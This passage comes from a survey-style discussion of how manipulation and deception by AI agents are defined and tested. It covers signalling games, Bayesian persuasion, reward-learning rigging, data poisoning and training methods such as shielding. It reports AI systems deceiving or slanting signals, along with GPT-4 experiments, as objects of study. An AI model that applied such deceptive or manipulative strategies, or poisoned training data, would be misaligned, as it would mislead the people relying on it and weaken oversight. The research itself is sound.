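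Training may never produce manipulation even when a system has an incentive to manipulate. Manipulation can also arise without that incentive, because language models can learn manipulative ways of talking by imitating text from the internet, even if nothing in their objective rewards them for the effect on a reader.

### Intent

Carroll and colleagues add intent in order to separate accidents from systematic behaviour. An agent trying out random actions might happen to mislead someone in a way that raises its reward, but it would be odd to call this manipulation if the agent never did it again. They say a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. There is no agreed test for intent in this sense.

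*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by what an agent would do if an outcome were guaranteed. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to receive it anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, since he would start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed regardless. More precisely, an agent intends an outcome of its policy if guaranteeing that outcome would make some alternative policy at least as good for it. The full definition allows for several outcomes that together give the agent its reason, and excludes any that aren't needed.

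An experimenter can test this behaviourally by fixing the outcome and seeing whether the agent changes what it does. For example, if the gate were always open, a shaper that had been helping only to get it opened would stop helping. Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with their definition if the agent acts optimally for its goals, even after the experimenter changes the environment, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. An agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path from its decision to its reward, the same condition Everitt and colleagues found for incentives.

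The test is harder to use on language models. Ward and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana", and it dropped hints about yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana first but carried on when the user mentioned an apple, as the test would predict. GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making an explosive when asked, but refused when they added that the user already knew how to make it. Under the test, this result implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user, though more plausibly the extra sentence made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about, or gave more weight to its training to avoid harm. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) finds a similar problem with testing beliefs. A language model's beliefs depend heavily on context, so a new prompt may change what the model believes or make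 it play a role, and it is difficult to tell which.

Even a perfect test of intention wouldn't separate manipulation from teaching. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that can keep people watching either by matching their tastes or by showing them addictive videos. It intends to make people watch in both cases, since it would have no reason to use either method if they were going to watch anyway. A teacher likewise intends a class to understand a theorem, since she stops explaining it once they do.

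### Covertness and harm

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Carroll and colleagues think it probably does, and define covertness as the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Researchers could ask people whether they noticed the influence, but people may misunderstand the system, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Researchers could instead measure how well people understand the system, but it is unclear whether covertness means that people don't know how the system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or that it is there.

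Carroll and colleagues argue that influence people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. Guilt trips don't fit either category well, since the target may resent a guilt trip and still have more than one acceptable option. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) also raise guilt trips as a counterexample in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*.

Harm seems easier to measure for artificial learners than for people, because a learner's reward shows how well it is doing. One common approach is to ask whether the target would have been better off if the shaper had acted differently, but the answer depends on what would have happened instead. If the baseline is how people were at the start, every change counts as harm, including what they learn from the news. If it is how they would have changed without the system, someone has to decide what "without the system" means. Carroll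 and colleagues point out that this decision can hide a value judgement, for example if people would have become more polarised anyway. Alon and colleagues use as their baseline how well the victim would have done if it had reasoned deeply enough about others to detect the bluff.

Franklin and colleagues quote a definition from an earlier version of Carroll and colleagues' paper. It calls a system manipulative if the system's behaviour looks like a deliberate and hidden attempt to change a person or another agent because the system has an incentive to do so. The definition doesn't require harm, and it explicitly includes other agents as targets. It also depends on what the target could be aware of, which is hard to specify for a simple learner.

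### A definition for language agents

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, had already proposed a definition that requires neither intent nor covertness. They were concerned with AI systems that act only by producing text. On their definition, such a system manipulates a person if the person registers something from it and responds in a way that benefits it, for at least one of these reasons:

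- the system has bypassed the person's rational deliberation
- the person has adopted a faulty mental state
- the system is putting pressure on the person by imposing a cost for not doing what it says.

Kenton and colleagues' definition combines the bypassing, trickery and pressure accounts, and any one of them is enough. It also requires a benefit to the system, which is meant to exclude mistakes. If a false statement gains the system nothing, they call it an error, because changing the system's objective wouldn't prevent it. They measure benefit by the system's training objective or by whatever goal its behaviour suggests. Carroll and colleagues object that the objective isn't always enough to identify manipulation, since a model can learn manipulative behaviour from its training data.

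Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition may be too broad. It could include a joke that works by briefly misleading the listener, a story that plays on the reader's emotions, or frightening pictures that persuade someone to stop smoking. They would rather detect too much than too little, and they leave open whether manipulation is always wrong. It is less clear whether the definition includes Yang and colleagues' experiment, in which a shaper rewards a learner for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. The shaper benefits, but it doesn't obviously penalize the learner for refusing.

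Kenton and colleagues define deception separately, using an idea from research on animal signals. A signal is deceptive if the receiver responds in a way that benefits the sender and would make sense if the signal meant that something was true, when it isn't. They add that withholding a signal can also be deceptive. White lies count too, even if they help the receiver. The sender doesn't need to intend or believe anything.

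### Belief, intention and deception in a causal game

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition that does include belief and intention, but tests for both through behaviour. It applies to structural causal games, which are causal diagrams with several agents, each having its own decisions and rewards. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that it was false. An agent intends an outcome in the sense that Ward and colleagues describe. One agent, S, then deceives another, T, about a statement if:

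1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes the statement, and it is false.
3. S doesn't believe the statement.

A signalling game illustrates the definition. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the signaller knows which. The target sees whether the signaller defends or retreats, then decides whether to attack. A strong signaller prefers to defend and a weak one prefers to retreat. The signaller earns 1 for taking its preferred action and 2 for not being attacked. The target earns 1 if it attacks a weak signaller or leaves a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise.

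Suppose the target attacks only when it sees a retreat. An honest signaller defends when strong, earning 3, and retreats when weak, earning 1. Its expected payoff is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, and the target always makes the right choice. If the signaller always defends, it still earns 3 when strong. When weak, it gives up the 1 point for retreating but avoids an attack, so it earns 2.

| Signaller's policy | Payoff when strong | Payoff when weak | Signaller's expected payoff | Target's expected payoff |
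|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 | 0.9 |

The signaller therefore does better by always defending. The target can't improve on its own policy either, because it is right 90% of the time if it leaves a defending signaller alone and would be right only 10% of the time if it attacked. The two policies form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

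When the signaller is weak, this equilibrium meets all three conditions for deception. The signaller intends to prevent an attack, because if the target were certain not to attack, the signaller could earn 3 every time by being honest. The target believes that the signaller is strong, because it holds back just as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong, and it would attack if it had seen weakness. This belief is false, and the signaller doesn't share it, since it would defend whatever it observed about itself. For the same reason, the signaller doesn't believe that it is weak either, although in the ordinary sense it knows that it is. This is also deception under Kenton and colleagues' definition, because the target's response benefits the signaller and would make sense only if defending meant that the signaller was strong.

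### Deceiving a target whose probabilities are correct

The target in this game has the probabilities right. Strong and weak signallers both defend every time, so the target learns nothing from seeing "defend". Bayesian updating gives 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9, and 90% of defending signallers are strong. The target would have the same belief even if it knew the signaller's exact policy.

The definition counts the target as having a false belief because it treats belief as yes or no rather than as a probability. If the signaller were strong with probability 0.51, always defending would still be an equilibrium, and the target would count as believing that the signaller was strong, just as it would at 0.99. Whether the target counts as having this belief also depends on the payoffs. A target that needed to be 95% sure before holding back would attack at 0.9, so it wouldn't count as believing that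 the signaller was strong.

The signaller hasn't given the target its belief either, since the target started with a probability of 0.9 and still has it after seeing "defend". The signaller has withheld the retreat that would have shown it was weak. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to "create or maintain" a belief that the model considers false. The signaller's behaviour fits that definition, but not the simpler idea that deceiving someone means causing a new false belief.

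Jaques and colleagues' measure of influence gives an honest signaller a higher score than a deceptive one. The honest signaller has an average influence of about 0.47 bits, because the target attacks after a retreat and holds back otherwise. The deceptive signaller always defends, so its influence is zero, because its policy contains no other action to compare with. A system that treated high influence as a sign of deception would therefore flag the honest signaller and miss the deceptive one.

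Whether the deceptive signaller has harmed the target depends on the baseline. The target earns 0.9, which is 0.1 less than it would earn if the signaller were honest. But it would also earn 0.9 if it couldn't see the signaller's action at all, because its best policy would then be never to attack.

This can still be called deception. A poker player can know exactly how often an opponent bluffs and still fold the better hand to a bluff, and most people would say that the opponent deceived the player on that hand. The definition by Sahbane and colleagues captures this sense of deception, in which someone is wrong about a particular case. But it doesn't distinguish this target from the one in the ally game, whose estimate is outdated. Both count as deceived whenever they trust the wrong player, but only the target in the ally game would keep making mistakes that it could avoid by correcting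 its model of the other player.

### Removing the incentive or blocking the policy

Sahbane and colleagues use their definition to compare two ways of training agents not to deceive. The first, from Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), is meant to protect "delicate" parts of the environment, such as people's political beliefs. It is hard to specify a good reward for these parts, and an agent could easily manipulate them. The method trains the agent only on the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part. The agent's reward is calculated as if that part had the value it would have had under some default action, so the agent gains nothing by changing it.

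In the signalling game, Sahbane and colleagues apply this by removing the arrow from the signaller's action to the target's decision during training. The signaller then gets a reward only for taking its preferred action, so it learns the honest policy of retreating when weak.

In their second game, the signaller sees a number that is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the target has to guess it from the signaller's report. The signaller usually gets a reward when the guess is right. One time in ten, though, it can get a larger reward if the target guesses the next number instead. Without any safeguard, the signaller learns to tell the truth nine times out of ten and lie the rest of the time. The target still does best by following the reports, because it is then right 90% of the time, compared with a third of the time if it guesses without them. Jaques and colleagues' argument about helpful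 messages does not account for this case.

Cutting the arrow prevents the lies but also leaves the signaller with no reason to tell the truth, because true and false reports affect its reward along the same path. All its reward depends on the target's guess, so it learns nothing and the target has to guess at random. The same would happen to a tutor trained this way if its only reward came from what its pupils learned.

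The second method, called shielding, blocks only the policies that count as deceptive. Training starts from a policy known to be safe. When the signaller finds a policy that earns more reward, an algorithm tests it against the definition of deception for every possible combination of hidden values, and the signaller adopts it only if it passes. Shielding produced the best honest policy in both games, while cutting the arrow did so only in the signalling game.

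These games are very small, with a single step and a target that never changes its policy. Testing every combination would quickly become impractical in larger games, and someone has to supply the initial safe policy and the statement that the signaller might deceive the target about. Any problem with the definition also affects shielding, which would block the signaller that always defends even though the target's probabilities are correct.

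Path-specific objectives have a different weakness. They remove the incentive to change the delicate part, but an agent can still change it as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore assume that the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right places but survives being used as a hammer. People's political beliefs may be stable in this sense, but a naive learner probably isn't, because it adjusts its policy after every experience, whether or not anyone meant to change it.

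### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has not settled which conditions are essential. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) defines three kinds of deception entirely by what an observer infers about a system's goal. In "diversionary" deception, the observer infers any wrong goal. In "targeted" deception, it infers a particular wrong goal that the system's user has chosen. In "equivocal" deception, it considers the true goal and a false one equally likely, so it may be uncertain without holding a false belief.

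*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) models a listener that updates naively, assuming that each claim is true with the same high probability. If that probability is 0.9 and the listener starts from even odds between two possibilities, it ends up 90% sure of whatever the speaker claims, even if the speaker always lies. The target in the signalling game is also 90% sure, but here that belief can be badly wrong.

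Other researchers put more weight on why the system acts. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that behavioural definitions are useful for classifying risks but too coarse to show that a model chose an output because it would mislead someone. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing people's decisions by deliberately bypassing or weakening their ability to reason, and treats deception as a special case. In an example from *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), an AI agent might tell someone to stand up because their vital signs suggest a health risk, or mainly because an insurer requires it. The advice is the same, but only the second case looks like exploitation. The paper concludes that current frameworks can't reliably distinguish support, persuasion and manipulation.

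Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, return to a definition without intention. A signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that differs from the sender's, acts reasonably on that belief, and so gives the sender an actual or potential benefit. To separate deception from error, they look for signals that recur in similar situations, become more likely when they benefit the sender, and change the receiver's behavior when an experimenter varies them. Researchers can test for these properties without deciding what the system intends.

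This definition doesn't require the receiver's belief to be false. Suppose a sender wrongly thinks the tiger is on the left and, hoping to mislead the receiver, says it is on the right, where it actually is. The receiver ends up with a true belief, but the sender may still have deceived it. Sahbane and colleagues' definition would exclude this case because it requires a false belief. Chen and colleagues also give Bayesian persuasion as an example of deception, even though the receiver knows the rule by which the sender decides what to reveal.

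## Choosing which true evidence another agent sees

Chen and colleagues count Bayesian persuasion as deception, while Breakey's definition of rational manipulation excludes it. The persuader decides what evidence to collect or reveal, but never says anything false. The target sees the result and updates its beliefs correctly. Even so, the persuader can often get its way much more frequently than it would by revealing everything.

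### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants to convict every defendant. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts if she thinks the chance of guilt is at least 50%. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report everything the investigation finds. The judge knows which investigation he chose and why.

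If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone, because 0.3 is below 0.5. If his investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. He does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for 3/7 of the innocent ones.

Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the innocent ones. When the judge sees this result, she correctly concludes that the chance of guilt is 50% and convicts. She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty.

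The judge gets 70 of the 100 verdicts right, the same number she would get right by acquitting everyone without looking at any evidence. The investigation therefore makes her no more accurate on average, and only the prosecutor benefits from it.

### The average-posterior rule

The figure of 60% follows from a simple rule about beliefs. The judge's prior is her belief before she sees the evidence, and her posterior is her belief afterwards. For each possible result *s*, the probability of that result times the posterior it produces is the probability that the defendant is guilty and the result is *s*. Adding these up over all the results gives

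Σ P(*s*) · P(guilty | *s*) = P(guilty).

The average posterior must therefore equal the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors that meets this condition "Bayes plausible". They prove that correct updating imposes no other restriction, so the prosecutor can produce any distribution of posteriors that averages 0.3.

Suppose the judge convicts a fraction *q* of defendants. Her posterior is at least 0.5 in those cases and at least 0 in the rest, so her average posterior is at least 0.5*q*. Since the average has to be 0.3, *q* can't exceed 0.6. To reach 0.6, the prosecutor has to make her posterior exactly 0.5 when she convicts and exactly 0 when she acquits. The investigation must therefore never clear a guilty defendant, and it must implicate equal numbers of guilty and innocent defendants. If it implicates a fraction *x* of the innocent defendants, then 0.7*x* = 0.3,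 so *x* = 3/7.

The prosecutor gains because the judge switches from acquitting to convicting once her belief in guilt reaches a threshold. His investigation leaves her with no suspicion of the defendants she acquits and just enough suspicion of the others to convict them. If she instead set sentences in proportion to her belief in guilt, and he cared only about their total length, no investigation would help him, because her average belief would always be 0.3.

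The rule stops the prosecutor from making the judge more suspicious on average. An investigation that sometimes raises her estimate must sometimes lower it. If she updates correctly, she also does at least as well on average as she would with no evidence, since she can always ignore what she sees. But she may gain nothing from the evidence, and the rule doesn't limit how often she does what the prosecutor wants, except through the threshold. The rule also assumes that she knows how likely each result is for guilty and innocent defendants. A target that learns its responses by trial and error to reduce its regret needs a different analysis.

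### Commitment to a known rule

The prosecutor's investigation is a signalling rule, which gives the probability of each signal in each possible state of the world. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender commits to this rule. He chooses it before he knows the state, the receiver knows the rule, and he reports the resulting signal truthfully.

Without commitment, the prosecutor could investigate privately and announce whatever he liked, so he would say that every defendant was guilty. A judge who expected this would ignore him and acquit everyone, and the conviction rate would fall from 60% to zero.

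He would do much better if the judge wrongly believed that he was still following the original rule. She would then convict all 100 defendants with a posterior of 0.5 for each, although only 30% were guilty. The average-posterior rule would no longer hold because she would be calculating with the wrong probabilities, like the target with the outdated estimate in the ally game. She could discover the error by checking a batch of old cases, if she ever learned who had been guilty.

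Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that commitment is often realistic. American prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. A sender who can't commit can gain at most as much by communicating as one who can.

A sender can sometimes reach that limit without committing to anything. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) gives an example in which a seller wants a buyer to adopt a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. The buyer gains 1 from a good product and loses 3 from a bad one. The target deciding whether to open the gate had the same payoffs, so the buyer also needs to be 75% sure that the product is good. The seller tests the product privately and chooses which results to show the buyer, but can't fake them.

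Suppose the seller has a 1/2 chance of being able to run only one test, a 1/4 chance of two, a 1/8 chance of three, and so on. A good product always passes, and a bad one passes 20% of the time. The seller runs as many tests as it can and shows the buyer a single pass if it gets one. A buyer who forgot about the hidden tests would conclude that the product had an 83% chance of being good. But a bad product gets at least one pass a third of the time, so the correct posterior is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/3), or exactly 75%. The buyer adopts the product, and the seller sells two times out of three, as often as it would with full commitment.

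This works because the buyer knows the seller's strategy and how many tests it is likely to have run. Arieli and Stewart also require that the seller can always run at least one test, and that the buyer can respond to unexpected disclosures in a way that gives the seller no reason to make them. They note that in models where the sender can sometimes change the message after seeing the result, it typically gets less than the full-commitment payoff.

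Often the receiver doesn't know the sender's signaling rule and has to learn it. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) examines how rules designed for a fully informed receiver perform worse when the receiver must infer them over repeated rounds. The receiver has to learn how signals relate to states, which it can't do from the signals alone. In *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (2026), the receiver learns from certified examples that the sender doesn't control. If the sender chose the examples, it could teach the receiver the wrong rule.

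### Selection that the target doesn't allow for

Kamenica and Gentzkow mention tobacco companies' studies of smoking as a setting where commitment is a reasonable approximation, because the companies may find it costly to suppress or distort the results. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes how the industry publicised independent research that happened to support its position, and funded further studies but published only the favourable ones. In 1954 its research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet emphasising such research.

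Weatherall and colleagues simulated this strategy. Scientists in their model choose between an established treatment that works half the time and a new one that works slightly more often, but they don't know at first that the new one is better. They test whichever treatment they think is better, share results with their neighbours and update by Bayes' rule. Policy makers start out sceptical of the new treatment and update on results from some of the scientists. A propagandist looks through all the scientists' results and shows the policy makers only those that make the new treatment look worse.

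In many of the simulations, the scientists correctly became almost certain that the new treatment was better, while the policy makers became almost certain that it was worse, even though nobody had falsified anything. Policy makers who listened to more scientists were harder to mislead.

Suppose the new treatment works either 60% or 40% of the time, and the target starts from even odds. In 25 trials, it succeeds 15 times and fails 10 times. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% rate by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5, so the full record gives odds of 1.5⁵, or an 88% chance that the treatment works 60% of the time. A target that sees only the 10 failures, and treats them as an unselected sample, puts that chance at 1.7%. But if it knew that there had been 25 trials and that it was seeing every failure, it could infer that the other 15 were successes and arrive at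 88%.

Weatherall and colleagues describe their policy makers as updating rationally on all the evidence they have. The policy makers do update rationally on the results they see, but unlike the judge and the buyer, they ignore the fact that someone has selected those results. They may also count a result twice if it reaches them from both a scientist and the propagandist. In a modified version of the model, journalists who intend no harm and try to report both sides fairly can have much the same effect as the propagandist.

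### Persuasion between reinforcement learners

Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to persuade other learning agents. One difficulty is that a receiver can learn to ignore its sender. Early in training the sender's signals are almost random, so the receiver gains nothing from using them. Once the receiver ignores the signals, the sender no longer benefits from making them informative, and neither agent can do better by changing its behavior alone.

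To prevent this, they train the sender under an "obedience constraint". If each signal recommends an action, the constraint is

Σₛ P(*s*) φ(*a* | *s*) [*w*(*s*, *a*) − *w*(*s*, *a′*)] ≥ 0 for all actions *a* and *a′*.

Here φ(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the sender recommends action *a* in state *s*, and *w* is the receiver's payoff. The constraint means that, on average across the situations in which the sender recommends *a*, following the advice gives the receiver at least as high a payoff as any other action.

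The first test is a game about recommendation letters. A third of students are strong and the rest are weak. An employer earns 1 for hiring a strong student, −1 for hiring a weak one and 0 for hiring nobody. A professor knows which students are strong and earns 1 whenever the employer hires someone. Suppose the professor recommends every strong student and a fraction *x* of the weak ones. Obedience requires that the employer do no worse by hiring recommended students than by hiring nobody, so 1/3 − (2/3)*x* ≥ 0 and *x* can be at most one half.

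| Professor's letters | Professor's expected payoff | Employer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 0 | 0 |
| Honest | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Recommend all strong students and just under half of the weak ones | Just under 2/3 | Just above 0 |

All three outcomes appeared in training. Without the constraint, the professor's letters became uninformative and the employer hired no one. DIAL, an earlier method for agents with a shared goal, trains the sender on feedback from the receiver and produced honest letters. Agents trained with the constraint learned the slanted letters that are best for the professor. The signal for "strong" was arbitrary and could be 1 or 0 depending on the run, but the employer learned to read it either way.

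In practice, Lin and colleagues use a looser constraint that doesn't tie each signal to an action, and they prove that it has the same best solution. A receiver can only obey or ignore a direct order, and a learner that gets a few bad orders may start ignoring them all. They also change how the sender learns. An ordinary policy gradient treats a signal like any other action, but their "signalling gradient" adds a term for how changing the signals would affect the receiver's choices.

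This gradient was essential in their second test, Reaching Goals. The receiver moves around a small grid and wants to reach a green apple but can't see it. The sender sees everything and wants the receiver to reach a red apple instead. Each loses points for every step the receiver spends away from its own preferred apple. The sender earned less when the receiver could see more for itself.

Lin and colleagues call the learned signals "somewhat deceptive" but say the signals don't reduce the two agents' total reward. In the letter game, the total is 2/3 whether the letters are honest or slanted, because the employer loses whatever the professor gains by slanting them. The total therefore can't show that the professor has taken almost all the benefit of the information. Requiring the employer to gain by some minimum margin made the professor more honest, up to a point where the professor was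 already very honest.

They also argue that repeated learning replaces the commitment assumption, because the receiver learns from experience whether to trust the signals. However, the sender has an unusual advantage during training because its gradient passes through the receiver's policy. They reply that this is normal in simulated training and that the sender no longer needs access to the receiver's policy once it is trained.

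A far-sighted employer could resist by refusing to hire anyone until the letters improved, even though following them would give a slightly higher payoff today. Lin and Zhu (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, develop this idea by giving the receiver a comparable power to commit. They separate the sender's private information from its right to make the first proposal, two advantages that the standard model combines. In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026), the sender instead receives a share of the receiver's reward. In the letter game, that share would have to be large to work. A professor who took a share *c* of the employer's gains and losses would still earn 1 − *c* from each weak student hired, so any share below 100% would leave some reason to exaggerate.

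### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, offer a formal way to separate informing a learner from pushing it. They consider an agent that is still learning what its reward function should be, and can act in ways that affect what it learns. The learning process is "unriggable" if the reward function the agent expects to end up with, averaged over everything that might happen, is the same whatever policy it follows. It is "uninfluenceable" if the agent is only finding out facts about its environment that already settle the matter. In symbols, there must be fixed probabilities P(*R* | μ) of each reward function *R* in each environment μ, such that after any history *h*

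P(*R* | *h*) = Σ_μ P(*R* | μ) P(μ | *h*).

In their example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor and decides by asking one parent. Reward is easier to earn in banking, so the child would prefer the answer "banker". The classification depends on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
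|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with either answer equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Independent answers, each equally likely to be either | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", for certain | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

A child asks one of its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor, and follows the answer. If the parents agree, the child learns something that was already true before it asked. If their answers are independent, the child can't improve its odds of hearing "banker", but its career still depends on whom it asks when the parents happen to disagree. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask, and it learns nothing from the answer.

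Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents on a grid version of this story, in which money was worth 10, a stethoscope was worth 1 and each step reduced the reward by 0.1. In the riggable case, the agent walked to the mother to hear the answer it already knew, then went back for the money, for a total reward of 9.5. Going straight to the money would have earned 9.9 under the same reward function. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided asking and took the money. They fixed this by having the agent learn from what the mother would have said if it had followed a fixed default policy, because its actual behaviour couldn't change that answer.

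The average-posterior rule is the same kind of condition as unriggability, with the shaper's behaviour as the policy and the target's belief as what is learned. The judge's belief is unriggable because it averages 0.3 whichever investigation the prosecutor chooses. It is also uninfluenceable because it estimates a fact that was already settled. The policy makers' beliefs are riggable because the propagandist can lower their average confidence in the better treatment.

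Unriggability is too weak a test. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess player that will play white or black depending on a coin toss and will earn a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded for its opponent's win instead. It is equally likely to end up wanting white to win either way, so the process is unriggable, but the swap lets it earn an easy reward by losing on purpose. Similarly, a shaper that made a target trust every enemy and distrust every ally would leave the target's average trust unchanged if there were equal numbers of each. Uninfluenceability rules this out. But the prosecutor's investigation passes even that stricter test, which requires only that the target learn about real facts, regardless of who chooses them.

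### Machine teaching and data poisoning

A teacher also selects evidence for its effect on a learner. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, describe a learner that has to find a threshold between 0 and 1, where numbers below the threshold are labeled negative and the rest positive. To find it within 0.001, the learner needs about 1,000 random examples, or about 10 if it can choose which numbers to have labeled. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above.

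In general, the teacher solves one optimisation problem that contains another:

minimise TeachingRisk(θ̂) + *c* · TeachingCost(*D*), where θ̂ = MachineLearning(*D*).

*D* is the set of examples, and θ̂ is the model the learner learns from it. The teacher looks for examples that bring the learner close to a chosen target at low cost, and *c* sets how much the cost matters. To do this exactly, the teacher has to know how the learner learns.

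Data poisoning, in which an attacker alters training data to corrupt a model, is the same problem with a harmful target. The problem usually penalizes large alterations, since they are easier to detect. For example, an attacker might send a spam filter emails designed to shift its threshold until certain spam gets through. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) credits Mei and Zhu with proving in 2015 that solving the two-level problem gives the best possible attack on simple models. The inner problem is much harder for neural networks, because the attacker can't retrain the whole network for every alteration it considers. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes approximate methods that avoid solving the inner problem explicitly.

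Zhu and colleagues distinguish an honest teacher, who must label examples correctly, from a lying one, who can use any label. But correctly labelled examples can still teach something false, so checking the labels isn't enough to tell a teacher from a poisoner. Suppose the true threshold is 0.3 and the learner guesses the midpoint between the nearest negative and positive examples. If an attacker shows it 0.29 as a negative and 0.91 as a positive, both labels are correct, but the learner puts the threshold at 0.6.

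A teacher can also use false labels to teach something true. Ridge regression is a method of fitting a line that shrinks the slope towards zero. Suppose the true line is *y* = 2*x* and the learner gets a single example at *x* = 1. With a standard amount of shrinkage, the correct label of 2 gives a slope of 1, while a false label of 4 gives the correct slope of 2. The teacher knows that the learner will shrink the slope, so it has to exaggerate the label to compensate.

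Most of these learners don't know that anyone is teaching them, so they treat their data as a random sample, as Weatherall and colleagues' policy makers do. This makes them easy to mislead. A learner that expects a helpful teacher can learn from fewer examples, because it can also draw conclusions from the teacher's choice of examples. Learners can also defend themselves if they expect an attacker, but they first have to work out whether the sender is helpful or hostile.

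### Demonstrating in order to teach

An agent can teach through its actions as well as through examples. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) compares doing a task with showing someone how to do it. A cook showing a beginner how to prepare chicken might wash their hands with exaggerated care so that the beginner notices raw meat is a hazard.

In the model, an observer watches an agent and uses Bayes' rule to infer its reward function, assuming that the agent is only doing the task. A demonstrator who wants to show the reward function *R* chooses a course of action *j* with probability proportional to P(*R* | *j*)^α, where P(*R* | *j*) is the probability the observer would assign to *R* after watching *j*. A higher α makes the demonstrator favour the most revealing courses of action more strongly.

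Ho and colleagues tested this on people. In one experiment, participants moved to one of three goals on a grid. Those who were showing a partner where the reward was chose the more revealing route 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 for those who were only trying to reach it. In a second experiment, participants lost points for crossing tiles of some colours but not others. Those who were demonstrating for a partner went out of their way to step on the safe colours and sometimes looped between them. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others, but won about the same number of points.

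Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard algorithm for inferring rewards from behaviour. The algorithm models every path as coming from someone who is just doing the task. That model was wrong for the demonstrators who were showing the task, but the algorithm still learned the true rewards better from their paths. Like the propagandist, these demonstrators choose evidence for its effect on a target that doesn't take the choice into account, but their choices make the target more accurate.

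### Is selecting true evidence manipulation?

Kamenica and Gentzkow ask about a receiver who knows that the sender chose the evidence "with the intent of manipulating her action for his own benefit". There is a good case for taking "manipulating" literally, because the prosecutor designs the investigation to be uninformative exactly where information would prevent a conviction, and half the people convicted are innocent. He is also a manipulator on Klenk's account, since he chooses his method for the verdicts it produces and doesn't care whether it helps the judge see the truth.

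The case against calling this manipulation is that the judge believes exactly what the evidence supports, and she does no worse than she would with no investigation. She also already knows what the prosecutor is doing, so telling her again would not change any verdict. The prosecutor's strategy therefore doesn't depend on secrecy, unlike Anna's selective arguments in Breakey's example. The propagandist also needs secrecy, because policy makers would discount the results if they knew how the propagandist chose them.

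This makes the propagandist a much clearer case of manipulation than the prosecutor, although both use only true evidence. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, since Ho and colleagues' algorithm didn't account for the fact that people were teaching it and learned more because they were. The propagandist uses the policy makers' ignorance of the selection to make their beliefs less accurate. The prosecutor doesn't do this to the judge, whose complaint is that the prosecutor chose the tests and she would have chosen better ones.

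## Hiding or revealing a role to an observer that updates its beliefs

A player's own behaviour can also be evidence. When a spy votes against a plan, the other players learn something about which side it is on, and the spy can take this into account when choosing its vote. Unlike the prosecutor, the spy hasn't committed to a rule that everyone knows, so the others must estimate how spies behave before they can interpret the vote. Researchers have trained agents to control what their actions reveal, first by rewarding them for misleading observers and later by having them learn which beliefs are worth causing.

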